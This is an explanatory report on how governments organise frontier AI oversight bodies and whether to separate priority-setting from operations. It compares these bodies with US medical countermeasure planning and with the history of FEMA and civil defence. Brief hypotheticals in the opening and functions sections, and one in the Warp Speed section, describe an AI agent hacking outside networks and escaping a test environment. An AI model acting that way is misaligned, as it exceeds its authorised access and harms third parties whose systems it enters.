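# How governments structure bodies to oversee frontier AI, and whether to separate priority-setting from operations

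## What a frontier AI oversight body does and which parts can be separated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Since 2023, several governments have created public bodies to test these models, write rules or guidance for the companies that develop them, and respond when the models cause harm. The bodies have different powers and sit in different parts of government. They all raise the old public administration question of whether the people who choose the priorities and divide the money should also run the daily work.

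Suppose a company's own tests show that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Someone has to decide whether the finding is serious enough to act on, and someone outside the company should probably repeat the test. Delaying the release takes legal power, which testers often lack. If the model has already broken into someone else's servers, someone also has to find out how. One office could do all four jobs, or each could go to a separate office.

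In early 2026, Britain had a body that tested frontier AI models but could not act on its findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that this body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had documented models completing cyber-security tasks at the level of a professional with over ten years' experience. A developer could refuse the institute early access to a model, and nobody was required to tell Parliament. Britain also lacked an effective system for reporting AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits.

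### The functions

A government has to place seven functions somewhere, even if it places some of them with the companies.

- Priority-setting is deciding which risks matter most, what must be achieved and how to divide money among the tasks. A decision to pay for tests of bioweapons knowledge before tests of bias is an example.
- Funding is supplying the money in the first place. Congress did this for the first US institute, one year at a time.
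- Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might set a model a series of hacking exercises, then try to talk it out of its refusals.
- Rule-making produces binding requirements, and the codes that spell them out. The EU AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models in the European Union, draws up codes of practice for their developers.
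- Enforcement makes developers comply, for instance by fining one that skipped a compulsory test.
- Incident response is the urgent work. If an AI agent enters an outside firm's computers, officials have to warn the firm, see that the developer cuts off the agent and make sure nobody deletes the logs.
- Investigation is the slower job of establishing causes: whether the agent got out through a badly configured test environment, say, or because managers ignored a warning.

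Evaluation and incident response belong to operations, the daily work of testing models, buying or building tools, inspecting firms and handling incidents.

Few public bodies do everything on the list. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, identifies nine functions among the government institutes of late 2024. Most institutes planned to concentrate on seven of them, which covered research, testing, guidance and cooperation. Only the EU AI Office was responsible for investigating breaches of domestic law. Even in Europe, much of the work after an incident falls to the company. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires the provider to investigate but does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings. Supervision and enforcement rest almost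 entirely with the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities.

Some analysts would put more of these powers in one place. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries on their oversight bodies, and gives the top grade for a body that has strong statutory independence, makes its own rules, has broad investigative powers and enforces directly. It also grades formal coordination between agencies, so a government that divides these powers among several bodies has to compensate by coordinating them well.

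### Functional and organisational separation

A government can separate two tasks functionally, by giving them to different units with different chiefs inside one organisation, or organisationally, by giving them to different organisations, each with its own head and budget.

New Zealand rebuilt its public service around the distinction between policy and operations in the 1980s and 1990s, and it has examples of the two combined and separated. Keith Manch, then head of the maritime safety regulator, Maritime New Zealand, described them in Regulatory Frontlines' *exploring issues about regulation policy and operations* (2019). The Department of Internal Affairs both made gambling policy and regulated gambling. For censorship, the Ministry of Justice made the policy and Internal Affairs carried it out. Maritime New Zealand was more separate still, as a Crown agent, a public body with some independence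 from government, while the Ministry of Transport was responsible for policy.

The gambling case shows that regulatory decisions can be independent of the minister even when one department handles both policy and operations. The Gambling Act 2003 assigns regulatory decisions to the department's chief executive and gives inspectors statutory powers, so the minister who makes the policy does not decide individual cases. Manch also pointed out that an integrated ministry still has separate teams or branches for policy and operations at some level, so separation is a matter of degree. For a frontier AI body, it is useful to know how high up the policy and operations chains of command meet: under a head of division, under the director, or only in the cabinet.

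The New Zealand terms do not fit AI oversight exactly. In New Zealand, "policy" meant advice on whether and how to regulate something, with what powers and through what kind of organisation. Priority-setting in AI oversight includes choices that a ministry might regard as management, such as how many testers work on cyber-attack and how many on biology.

### Four splits that people confuse

Arguments about structure often slide between four different divisions, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

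Separating priority-setting from operations means that one unit decides what the work is for and another, under a different head, carries it out. The first unit might allocate a third of next year's budget to tests for loss of human control, and the second would run those tests.

The reason to separate promotion from oversight is that the two missions conflict. The CSIS list of functions includes encouraging domestic AI innovation, and a body with that duty has a reason to go easy on the firms it examines. The danger is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, noted that the EU AI Office and Singapore's institute both had to balance safety against innovation and adoption.

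Separating operations from investigation keeps a body from having to investigate its own work. If a government team tested a model and wrongly judged its safeguards sound, the team's own test records would be part of the evidence in a later investigation.

A government can separate rule-setting from testing by keeping the power to decide and leaving the laboratory work to firms or non-profits. Private bodies that a government recognises to test or audit AI developers are called independent verification organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) holds that their findings are evidence, not verdicts. In its scheme, a standards body develops the criteria for evaluations and for certifying evaluators, courts may weigh the findings when they decide liability, insurers use them to price cover, and an arbitration authority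 makes the final decision in disputes between a tester and a company.

A government can make any of these divisions without the others. For example, a regulator might have no duty to promote AI, buy its tests from private evaluators and leave accident investigations to an independent board. If one director still chooses which risks to address, allocates the budget and manages the testing contracts, the regulator has not separated priority-setting from operations.

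### The case for separating priorities from operations

People who run a programme tend to think it deserves more money. They may be right, and they need not be dishonest. A team that has spent two years building a range for cyber-attack tests knows much more about cyber-attack than about risks it has never measured, so its advice on next year's priorities will lean towards what it already does. Graham Scott gave this reason for separating policy advice from operations in an account of the New Zealand reforms, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines. He wrote that operating agencies had valuable practical experience, but that the government's advice on policy and resources should not come mainly from "parties with a direct interest in the service delivery".

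The reformers called the problem "provider capture", meaning that officials and service providers had come to steer the ministers who were supposed to direct them. Whitcombe (2008), in *Contributions and Challenges of 'New Public Management'*, interviewed ministers from the government that took office in 1984, and they recalled experiencing such capture. These ministers went on to break up the departments, so they had some stake in remembering it that way.

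Another argument for separating priority-setting from operations is that urgent work displaces planning. Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how organisations make decisions, wrote in *Strategy and organizational evolution* (1993) that large organisations put off long-range planning because, unlike everyday pressures and crises, it has no deadline. He called a special planning unit the obvious remedy, since it would have no other work to divert it. Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning* reprints the passage at length. Simon was writing about business firms, but a testing institute seems likely to have the same problem. A company that offers early access shortly before a release in effect sets the testers' timetable, and work on a risk that may be three years away can always be put off until the next model is out.

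The people who chose and ran a set of tests are also badly placed to report that the tests produced nothing useful. Outsiders have done little to evaluate such work. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, found few empirical studies of whether summits, codes of conduct or networks of safety institutes had changed what developers do. A separate priority-setting office that controls the funding could at least require an evaluation of a programme's results before renewing it.

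Voluntary testing is another reason to separate priority-setting from operations. Where the law does not require companies to hand over their models, testers depend on the companies' goodwill. If the testers also set the priorities, they may give awkward questions lower priority because they could lose access by asking them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recorded a related criticism that the early institutes' productively close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. A separate strategy office would not depend on the companies' goodwill in the same way, though companies could lobby it too.

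### The case against

The main objection is that planners who take no part in operations stop understanding them. New Zealand's Treasury, whose briefings set out the design for the reforms, wrote in a 1987 document, "Policy advice, divorced from considerations of reality, is bad advice". It urged ministers to decide case by case. In a 1988 conference paper, Scott and his colleague Bushnell also cautioned that good advice might need close involvement in operations. Both later told Whitcombe that governments had ignored the caution and applied the split everywhere.

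Simon doubted his own obvious remedy for two reasons. Good planners attract requests for advice from all over the organisation, so they end up with short-deadline work anyway. And the more an organisation isolates its planners, the harder it is for them to influence anything, because people who took no part in a plan struggle to understand or accept it. He recommended rotating staff between planning and line jobs, even if that meant losing some expertise.

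The history of nuclear strategy is a similar warning. Wallsten wants an independent research institution for AI modelled partly on the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation that developed much of the theory of deterrence. He concedes that this theory was far removed from the accident-prone work of handling the weapons. Citing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons management, he writes that engineers who improvised and learned from near misses contributed more to safety than RAND's frameworks did.

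The knowledge problem may be worse with AI, because what planners would order is so poorly specified. Separation works most easily when one side can say exactly what it wants and check that it got it. CSIS observed in 2024 that governments lacked consensus on what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, and on the steps in testing one. An office that asks for "adequate" tests of cyber capability therefore has to rely on the testers to define "adequate", which returns much of the priority-setting to them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, preferred to keep research, testing and guidance together so that each would improve the others. CSIS accepted the reasoning but noted that it was unusual for one government entity to do all three.

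Separation can also slow work down. Simon noticed that Japanese manufacturers turned ideas into production lines quickly because manufacturing engineers joined the design work almost from the start and learned its constraints before the design was final. The drawback was that designers gave some of their attention to production problems. If a testing team discovers an unexpected ability in a model that ships in ten days, it may not have time to ask another organisation for permission to change its plans.

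Finally, each side can blame the other when something fails. Operators can say the strategy was unrealistic and strategists can say it was carried out badly, which leaves the legislature with two plausible accounts of who failed. Manch described a less visible form of this problem in New Zealand, where the Productivity Commission found that governments tended to "set and forget" their rules. Operational staff saw the defects every day, but policy staff had little time to fix old rules because ministers wanted new ones.

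People disagree about how much the structure itself causes these problems. Manch heard the same complaints from people in integrated and separated ministries, and concluded that the significant causes lay elsewhere. His evidence came from conversations over a long career, so it shows little more than that merging priority-setting with operations does not always solve the problems.

New Zealand partly reversed course after the change of government in 1999 and began rejoining some agencies. Gregory's *All the King's Horses and All the King's Men* describes a government plan of January 2003 that included undoing the policy–operations split in certain cases. In 2001 the Ministry of Social Policy and the Department of Work and Income became one ministry, with the stated aim of better coordinating policy and operations. Whitcombe listed fifteen actions of this period in the social sector, and in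 five of them agencies returned to or merged with their former departments. In 2004, however, the transport ministry took over policy functions from two operating agencies, which sharpened the division there. Later governments thought the blanket split had fragmented the public service, but the evidence for their reasons comes from their own announcements and does not show that services improved after the change.

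### The first government institutes

Governments set up the first AI bodies quickly, so none of these arguments had much time to influence them. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. All were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The EU AI Office dates from the same months, but it enforces the law as well as testing models.

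The table gives historical figures, as the Centre for Future Generations and CSIS reported them in 2024. They are no guide to present budgets.

| Body | Host | Main functions at the start | First budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Evaluations, safety research, international coordination | £100 million |
| US AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Evaluations, research, standards | $10 million for 2024/25 |
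| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods, research into standards | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Directorate-General of the European Commission for digital policy | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million for setup |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Testing, research | S$50 million setup grant (2022) |

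The sums are hard to compare. The British figure was an initial investment, and the government had also promised to hold yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. Sources told CSIS that the institute was spending about £50 million a year. The American figure covered a single year and depended on Congress. The European money came from existing budgets and funded an office with a far wider remit than testing.

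The institutes' host organisations varied as much as their budgets. A science ministry, a standards agency and a regulator's parent department each have their own habits, and CSIS thought the choice of host might affect an institute's focus and capacity. When the EU AI Office was only months old, the Centre for Future Generations suggested that it could find it harder to win companies' trust while also enforcing rules against them. According to Araujo and colleagues, critics of the first wave of institutes worried that they specialised too narrowly, might neglect fairness or competitiveness, and duplicated existing standards bodies.

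The two leading institutes changed their names in 2025, Britain's to the AI Security Institute in February and America's to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Wallsten takes this as proof that bodies inside government are politically fragile, and would give his proposed research institution an irrevocable endowment so that its funder could not pressure the researchers. His argument is stronger for the American institute, whose mission he says was completely transformed, than for the British one. UK AISI lost some of its declared scope but kept testing models and took on a larger international role.

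That role was in the institutes' international network. Governments launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and technical experts from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in San Francisco that November. The founding statement did not settle who would lead or how members would vote, so CSIS described a flat arrangement in which members acted by consensus or opted in. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate it. According to UK AISI (2026), the network still had the same ten members in 2026 and had published a document on best practice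 in evaluation.

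## Medical countermeasures in the United States: requirements set apart from purchasing

American preparations for biological attacks and epidemics have a longer record than the AI institutes, which are too young to show what happens over a decade when a government separates priority-setting from operations. From about 2006, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) kept the staff who worked out which vaccines and drugs the country needed apart from the staff who bought them. It combined the two groups in 2017 and separated them again in 2020. As in AI oversight, officials had to choose which of many unlikely disasters to prepare for without knowing which would come first.

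### The four bodies and a purchase

Medical countermeasures include vaccines, antibiotics, antitoxins, masks, ventilators and diagnostic tests. Four bodies choose, buy or store them.

- The Strategic National Stockpile keeps them in warehouses around the country. Congress first funded it in 1998 with chemical and biological attacks in mind, and later added work on influenza, hurricanes and Ebola.
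- The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) leads the health department's preparations for emergencies. It dates from 2006, and until 2022 its name was the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response.
- The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a part of ASPR, pays companies to take products through the late stages of development and signs the first contracts to buy them.
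- The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) recommends what to develop and stockpile, and how much. Despite its name it is a committee. ASPR leads it, and its members come from the health agencies and from departments such as Defense and Homeland Security.

Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023) records that Congress moved the stockpile from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and returned it in 2004. ASPR took over the stockpile's operation in 2018.

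Anthrax vaccine is a good example of how the system works. The National Academies' *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2021), a review that ASPR commissioned, quotes an account of the procedure from a 2005 congressional hearing.

1. The Department of Homeland Security determines that anthrax is a material threat, meaning one serious enough to affect national security. By mid-2005 it had made four such determinations, for anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological or nuclear devices.
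2. HHS estimates what an attack would do to public health, works out what countermeasures it would need, and checks whether any exist or could be developed.
3. An interagency committee recommends what to acquire. In 2005 this was a subcommittee that the White House had convened after the attacks of September 2001. PHEMCE later took over the role.
4. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, approves the requirement.
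5. HHS asks companies for proposals and signs a contract. Since 2006 BARDA has handled the contracts for new products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
6. The company delivers the vaccine to the stockpile, which stores it, guards it and replaces it when it expires.

The money for step five came from the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set up a ten-year, $5.6 billion fund. Few customers other than governments want an anthrax vaccine, so a company needs some assurance that the government will buy one. Even with the fund, no large drug company bid for the contract to develop a newer anthrax vaccine, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. VaxGen, a company with only one other product in development, took the contract and had spent about $175 million of its own money when the government cancelled it. The government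 kept buying an older vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions for the stockpile.

Once a product is in the stockpile, an annual review recommends whether to hold more or less of it. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes how PHEMCE ran these reviews under a 2014 procedure. Expert teams scored every product on five weighted criteria: how critical it was in an emergency, how many threats it could treat, how well it worked, how easy it was to maintain and how easy it was to use. The work took a year and guided purchases three years ahead. The 2016 review covered the stock held in March 2016, was ready in May 2017 and made recommendations for fiscal year 2019. Stockpile officials then drew up a spending plan, and senior HHS officials made the trade-offs.

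PHEMCE therefore did only part of the priority-setting. It ranked the needs and stated the quantities needed, while other officials and Congress divided the money.

### Why the requirements staff sat apart from the buyers

A committee of busy officials depends on the staff who prepare its papers. PHEMCE's staff worked in ASPR's Division of Requirements, outside the offices that ran programmes. According to the National Academies, ASPR wanted a unit responsible for making sure that meetings took place and legally required reports came out, and it wanted to limit programme staff's influence on policy decisions.

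The second reason is a version of the provider-capture argument from New Zealand. Suppose BARDA has spent eight years helping a company develop an antitoxin. BARDA's staff know the product well and believe in it. They also know that if nobody orders any, the company may close the production line, wasting the public money spent on development. If the same staff write the statement of what the country needs, they will probably include the antitoxin, and nobody without a stake in it will have compared it with the alternatives.

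The opposite risk is that people who don't do the buying will ask for things nobody can supply or afford. GAO found that, at the time of the 2021 review, the recommended list included five types of countermeasure for which no treatment existed. One ASPR official thought that meeting every recommended quantity would cost billions of dollars a year more than the stockpile received. Asking for a drug that does not exist can still be useful, because developers learn what the government would buy. But a list is less useful when it costs far more than the budget, because someone else has to decide what to leave out.

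The separation between setting requirements and purchasing was functional and fairly weak. The same assistant secretary led PHEMCE and oversaw BARDA, and BARDA's director could set up PHEMCE's project teams on acquisition. The buyers took part in the discussion but did not manage the staff who ran the requirements process.

### The 2017 move and the missing reviews

In 2017 ASPR reassigned management of PHEMCE to BARDA and the assistant secretary's immediate office. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS inspector general, found that PHEMCE held no meetings from 2018 to 2020. ASPR did not carry out the legally required stockpile reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019. PHEMCE's strategy and implementation plan, which sets out the government's priorities for countermeasures, appeared in December 2017 and not again until October 2022.

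ASPR restructured the whole process in the same period that BARDA, the buyer, took over the committee that was supposed to instruct it. People involved had complained that PHEMCE was too slow, so ASPR made decision-making more top-down. It narrowed the committee's scope to development and procurement, limited the range of threats it considered and cut the number of expert teams that met regularly. The stockpile itself moved from CDC to ASPR in October 2018, and the auditors could not find a plan for integrating it. Any of these changes could have interrupted the reviews even without the transfer to BARDA.

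ASPR officials told GAO that the reorganisation had left nobody responsible for completing the reviews. If they were right, the problem came from breaking up the unit that had that duty. Having one named official in charge of the review might have mattered more to finishing it on time than whether the office was merged or separate.

Events after 2020 also make the transfer look less important. ASPR put PHEMCE's staff back in the Division of Requirements in 2020, but PHEMCE did not resume work until February 2022. The 2020 review, due in March 2021, reached Congress in April 2022. Restoring the old structure was not enough to restart the work. The delay does not show that separation is useless, though, because COVID-19 was taking up the same people's time.

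The contents of the reviews are better evidence for separation. The law, as printed in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), requires the health secretary to review the stockpile in consultation with PHEMCE. While PHEMCE was inactive, ASPR officials, including some from BARDA, wrote the 2020 and 2021 reviews with limited input from other agencies. HHS later conceded to GAO that this shortcut had not involved more rigorous analysis. Both reviews recommended closing every gap in the stockpile, without ranking them, on the assumption that money was unlimited. The 2020 review raised the recommended quantities of three types of countermeasure, and the 2021 review returned them to 2016 levels. CDC officials said the changes lacked a clear rationale. The earlier reviews, led by PHEMCE, had scored products against fixed criteria, and some had proposed cuts to fit the budget.

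This comparison supports keeping the buyers from running the requirements process, but it is based on two reviews that officials wrote during a pandemic while trying to catch up on their legal duties. GAO's public report also leaves out sensitive details of the stockpile, so outsiders cannot check whether the increases favoured products that BARDA had paid for.

HHS OIG argued that the missing reviews contributed to the mask shortage in 2020, because purchases for the stockpile were based on old information. The timetable suggests a smaller effect, since a 2017 review would have guided purchases for fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019, only three months before the first American cases of COVID-19.

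The completed reviews had not made masks a priority either. Greg Burel, the former director of the stockpile, testified in June 2020 that PHEMCE, without more funding, had recommended against buying protective equipment that was normally available commercially. Official reports on the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had already stressed that the country needed its own manufacturers of such equipment. So when the separate committee was working normally, it knew of the problem and gave priority to other things.

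### Anthrax vaccine and the weight of old commitments

GAO calculated that HHS committed about $4.8 billion to countermeasures for the stockpile in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of this, about three-quarters, was for anthrax and smallpox. Protective equipment received about $6 million, or 0.1 per cent.

The share spent on anthrax vaccine alone is harder to determine. Powers (2011), in *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*, reported that CDC had agreed to buy 44.75 million doses from Emergent over five years for up to $1.25 billion, or $250 million a year if spread evenly. Congress appropriated $522 million for the stockpile in fiscal year 2013, its lowest regular appropriation of the decade, so the vaccine could have accounted for 48 per cent of that year's funding. Fitzhugh (2016), in *U.S. federal agencies pledge up to $1.1B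 for Emergent Biosolutions' anthrax vaccine*, reported follow-on purchases on a similar scale.

A New York Times investigation made the spending a political issue in March 2021, but reports of the investigation's main figure differ. Buntz (2021) wrote in *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* that the vaccine had taken "almost half" of the stockpile's budget over ten years. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* put it at more than half of the annual budget. The contract figures fit "almost half" in the year with the smallest budget, if the government bought every dose. More than half looks too high for an average over the decade.

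One decision to stock anthrax vaccine commits the government to many later purchases, because the vaccine expires after four years. Officials said that for many years much of the stockpile's appropriation had gone to maintaining what it already held. BARDA's successes made this worse, because when BARDA brings a new product through development and buys the first supply, the stockpile has to store it and pay for replacements. Silver-coated bandages for burns are a small example. BARDA began funding studies of new uses for them in 2013 and bought some for the stockpile in 2015, and by fiscal year 2020 the stockpile was paying to maintain the supply.

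BARDA officials pointed out that no law or agreement required the stockpile to take on their products. In practice it usually did, and BARDA-supported products accounted for 66 per cent of the spending GAO examined. For fiscal year 2022, HHS estimated that the stockpile would need $672 million to buy all the BARDA-supported products ready for transfer, and $1.8 billion in total, including the cost of maintaining its existing stock. Congress appropriated $845 million.

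So old commitments crowded out other needs while a separate committee was setting the requirements. The committee sometimes resisted. Earlier reviews had proposed holding less anthrax vaccine, and the 2015 review proposed cutting both the vaccine and antibiotics for anthrax. But in the 2016 review, the committee in effect accepted a supplier's survival as a national requirement. That review listed five products to buy first so that their production lines would stay open. Four of them, for anthrax and smallpox, came from one manufacturer, which told investors that the US government was its principal customer. HHS committed $1.7 billion to those four products over the seven years.

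Officials defended the pattern of spending on several grounds. Anthrax and smallpox had long been priorities, and products against them existed, while many countermeasures for other threats were still in development. Large stocks expire and need replacing. These products have no commercial market and little competition to make them, so the government pays high prices and might lose the only producer if it stopped buying. Companies also need stable requirements to invest.

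This defence is reasonable, because a hospital can normally order masks, but nobody can order an anthrax vaccine that no company makes. The reasoning failed in 2020 because every country wanted masks at once. A government exercise in August 2019 had predicted this for an influenza pandemic, but ASPR did not circulate the findings until January 2020. The officials' account also leaves out lobbying. Buntz noted that the Times had described Emergent's efforts to persuade the government to buy millions of doses, and the White House announced an audit of the stockpile after the article appeared.

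Congress had already tried to address the purchaser's bias more directly. A 2019 law requires ASPR to consider all products equally for the stockpile, whether or not BARDA paid for their development. It also required ASPR to explain its procedure in the next review. ASPR left out the explanation, and officials were still writing the procedure down when GAO reported in October 2022.

### Operation Warp Speed

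In May 2020 the White House launched Operation Warp Speed, which did not separate setting requirements from purchasing. HHS and the Department of Defense jointly led the programme, which aimed to have 300 million doses of a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. The same leaders set the strategy and carried it out, with authority to make urgent decisions and to take on some of the manufacturers' financial risk. They did not use PHEMCE, and none of the programme's officials mentioned it when they met the National Academies committee.

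Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, about seven months after the programme began, whereas vaccines had normally taken years to develop. The programme missed its target for doses, but both critics and supporters of the government's wider response considered it a success.

Warp Speed built on a good deal of earlier work. The National Academies committee heard that it drew on two decades of PHEMCE activity and employed PHEMCE's staff and many of its leaders. The Senate HELP Committee's *Reforming and Strengthening ASPR* (2021), a policy brief by the committee's senior Republican, Richard Burr, gave more of the credit to BARDA. In the ten years before the pandemic, BARDA had built partnerships with drug and biotechnology companies, which Warp Speed expanded. The Defense Department added its experience of large contracts and logistics. Nobody can say how a similar programme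 would have done without that preparation, so Warp Speed is weak evidence that a government can do without a standing planning body.

Warp Speed is better evidence for joining strategy to execution in an emergency. Even there, its leaders had an easier choice than PHEMCE did, because the pandemic had already settled which disease mattered most and they did not have to divide a fixed sum between threats. PHEMCE had to weigh anthrax against smallpox, nerve agents and a virus that nobody had yet seen, with a budget that could not cover them all. An AI agency might likewise want one person in command while a model is running out of control on other people's networks, but have someone else decide how to divide the next year's testing budget.

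The National Academies left open whether the government should create a new body like Warp Speed in each emergency or plan in advance for PHEMCE to expand. The committee warned that Warp Speed's successor and PHEMCE should neither compete nor duplicate each other's work.

### ASPR becomes an operating agency

Emergency programmes had bypassed ASPR before Warp Speed. Burr complained in his brief that the Obama administration had run the 2014 to 2016 Ebola response through a separate White House structure, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had taken over the lead on COVID-19 in March 2020. He wanted Congress to put ASPR at the centre of the department's response.

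ASPR was already taking on more operational work. It had always run BARDA and the medical teams that the government sends to disasters. It added the stockpile in 2018, public health supply chains in 2020 and, at the start of 2022, a new unit to coordinate the department's operations and response. In July 2022 the health secretary made ASPR an operating division, the same category as CDC and the Food and Drug Administration. The head of ASPR told staff that the work had reached the limits of what an office meant to support the secretary could do. The new status would give ASPR more power to hire and sign contracts, and would let it mobilise a national response faster.

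These are good reasons for an agency that has to move supplies in a crisis. But PHEMCE's chair, the head of ASPR, now runs a large operating agency with its own warehouses, contractors and deployable staff. Separation from the buyers depends on where the chair places PHEMCE's small staff within that agency. The head of ASPR has moved them once and could do so again without asking Congress. ASPR also formed a council of its senior officials to approve changes to requirements, but in 2022 officials told GAO that they had not yet worked out how the council would fit with PHEMCE.

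The regular documents later resumed. ASPR told its auditors that it had sent Congress a new strategy and implementation plan in October 2022, a multi-year budget in March 2023 and a stockpile review in May 2023.

On 27 March 2025, HHS announced that it would transfer ASPR to CDC as part of a wider restructuring, according to HHS OIG's *Physical Security and Inventory Review of Stockpile Site D*. This would have reversed the stockpile's 2018 move out of CDC and brought BARDA into CDC as well. More than a year later, there was little visible sign of the transfer. In April 2026, ASPR's web page *Medical Countermeasures Strategic Planning and Committees* still described BARDA as part of ASPR and ASPR as the leader of PHEMCE, and it listed a strategy and implementation plan from 2024. The page does not mention CDC, so it does not show whether ASPR's head now reports there. A third-party copy of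 federal audit records from May 2026 listed all six recommendations from HHS OIG's stockpile audit as still open, including the one to reinstate the annual review.

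## Civil defence and FEMA: preparedness split from disaster response

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the US government's response to hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. In 2003 its parent department began moving FEMA's preparedness work to other offices. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, before the last transfer, and Congress reversed the policy the following year. Of the older cases, this is the closest to a test of separating preparation from operations, though FEMA had several other problems at the same time.

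These functions had moved between agencies many times before. FEMA and its predecessors used the same staff and money to prepare for both nuclear war and storms, so arguments about who should do the planning also concerned which threats to plan for.

### From the civil defence agency to FEMA

Civil defence meant protecting civilians and industry from enemy attack. President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, the year after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and Congress made it an independent agency a few weeks later. According to Hogue and Bea's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (2006), the agency drew up the national plans, ran training, bought and stored supplies, and made grants to states. It therefore handled strategy, funding and operations for civil defence. A separate Office of Defense Mobilization, under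 the President, planned for the war economy.

Another 1950 law covered natural disasters. It allowed federal agencies to lend equipment, distribute food and clear debris when a disaster overwhelmed a state. The federal housing agency administered this relief until 1953, when the civil defence agency took it over. Most states then put their disaster work under their civil defence directors.

In 1961 the government divided the functions between an Office of Civil Defense in the Pentagon and an Office of Emergency Planning in the Executive Office of the President, according to Lucie (2019), in *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*. On paper this came close to separating priority-setting from operations, with the planners near the President and the operators in a large department. Congress still controlled the money, and voted almost $1 billion in one year of the early 1960s, when tension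 with the Soviet Union was high. Annual funding otherwise rarely passed $200 million.

No attack on the United States ever tested the 1961 arrangement. Shelters were scarce both before and after 1961. In March 1960 Congress learned that 35 states and 66 cities could count only 1,565 home fallout shelters in total. By October 1962 the national survey had licensed public shelter space for 2.8 per cent of North Carolina's residents.

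By the late 1970s the Pentagon still ran civil defence, the General Services Administration (the government's property and purchasing agency) had a preparedness office, and the housing department ran disaster relief. President Carter merged all three into FEMA in 1979. One of his main reasons was to link preparedness, response and mitigation (reducing the damage from future disasters) in one agency.

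### The dual-purpose bargain

Washington wanted the states to prepare for nuclear war, while governors wanted help with floods and storms. Using one programme for both gave each side part of what it wanted. By 1955, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed their civil defence programmes to deal with natural disasters (Roberts 2014, *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*). National leaders accepted this because it was hard to persuade states to support a programme for a foreign attack unless they could also use it day to day.

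Federal funding initially gave Washington little control over state and local civil defence. The 1950 act did not allow federal funds to pay for state and local equipment or staff, so the states and cities that paid for them had a strong claim to decide how to use them. Congress formally authorised limited use of civil defence resources for natural disasters only in 1980, decades after states had begun using them that way.

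When Hurricane Betsy flooded the New Orleans area in 1965, 30,000 of the 40,000 people in St Bernard Parish had to leave their homes. The local civil defence agency found them shelter in schools and gyms. Edward Teller, the nuclear weapons scientist, complained that better civil defence would have evacuated people faster, and that a city unprepared for a hurricane was certainly unprepared for a bomb. City officials rejected the criticism, but they and Teller both assumed that dealing with hurricanes was civil defence's job.

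Local organisations could outlive the programme that created them. Portland, Oregon, closed its civil defence agency in 1963, after the agency performed poorly in a storm that killed forty people. The city's police and fire services took over the underground command centre and the planning of evacuation routes.

Roberts considers this history a success. He accepts that civil defence would never have protected the population from a large nuclear attack. But he argues that it left behind working local organisations and drew in far more volunteers than today's homeland security programmes, because the federal government let states adapt it to their own dangers.

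### Witt and the end of the war mission

FEMA still focused heavily on preparing for war in the early 1990s. Nearly half the agency worked on civil defence and other military tasks, and almost a third of its 2,746 full-time employees held classified posts. After Hurricane Andrew devastated part of Florida in August 1992, Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government works, to review the agency. The reviewers found that FEMA's National Preparedness Directorate could have helped to assess damage and set up communications at the scene. FEMA had not made full use of it, partly because the federal response plan had no procedure for doing so. The 1979 merger had put civil defence and disaster response under one director without combining their day-to-day work.

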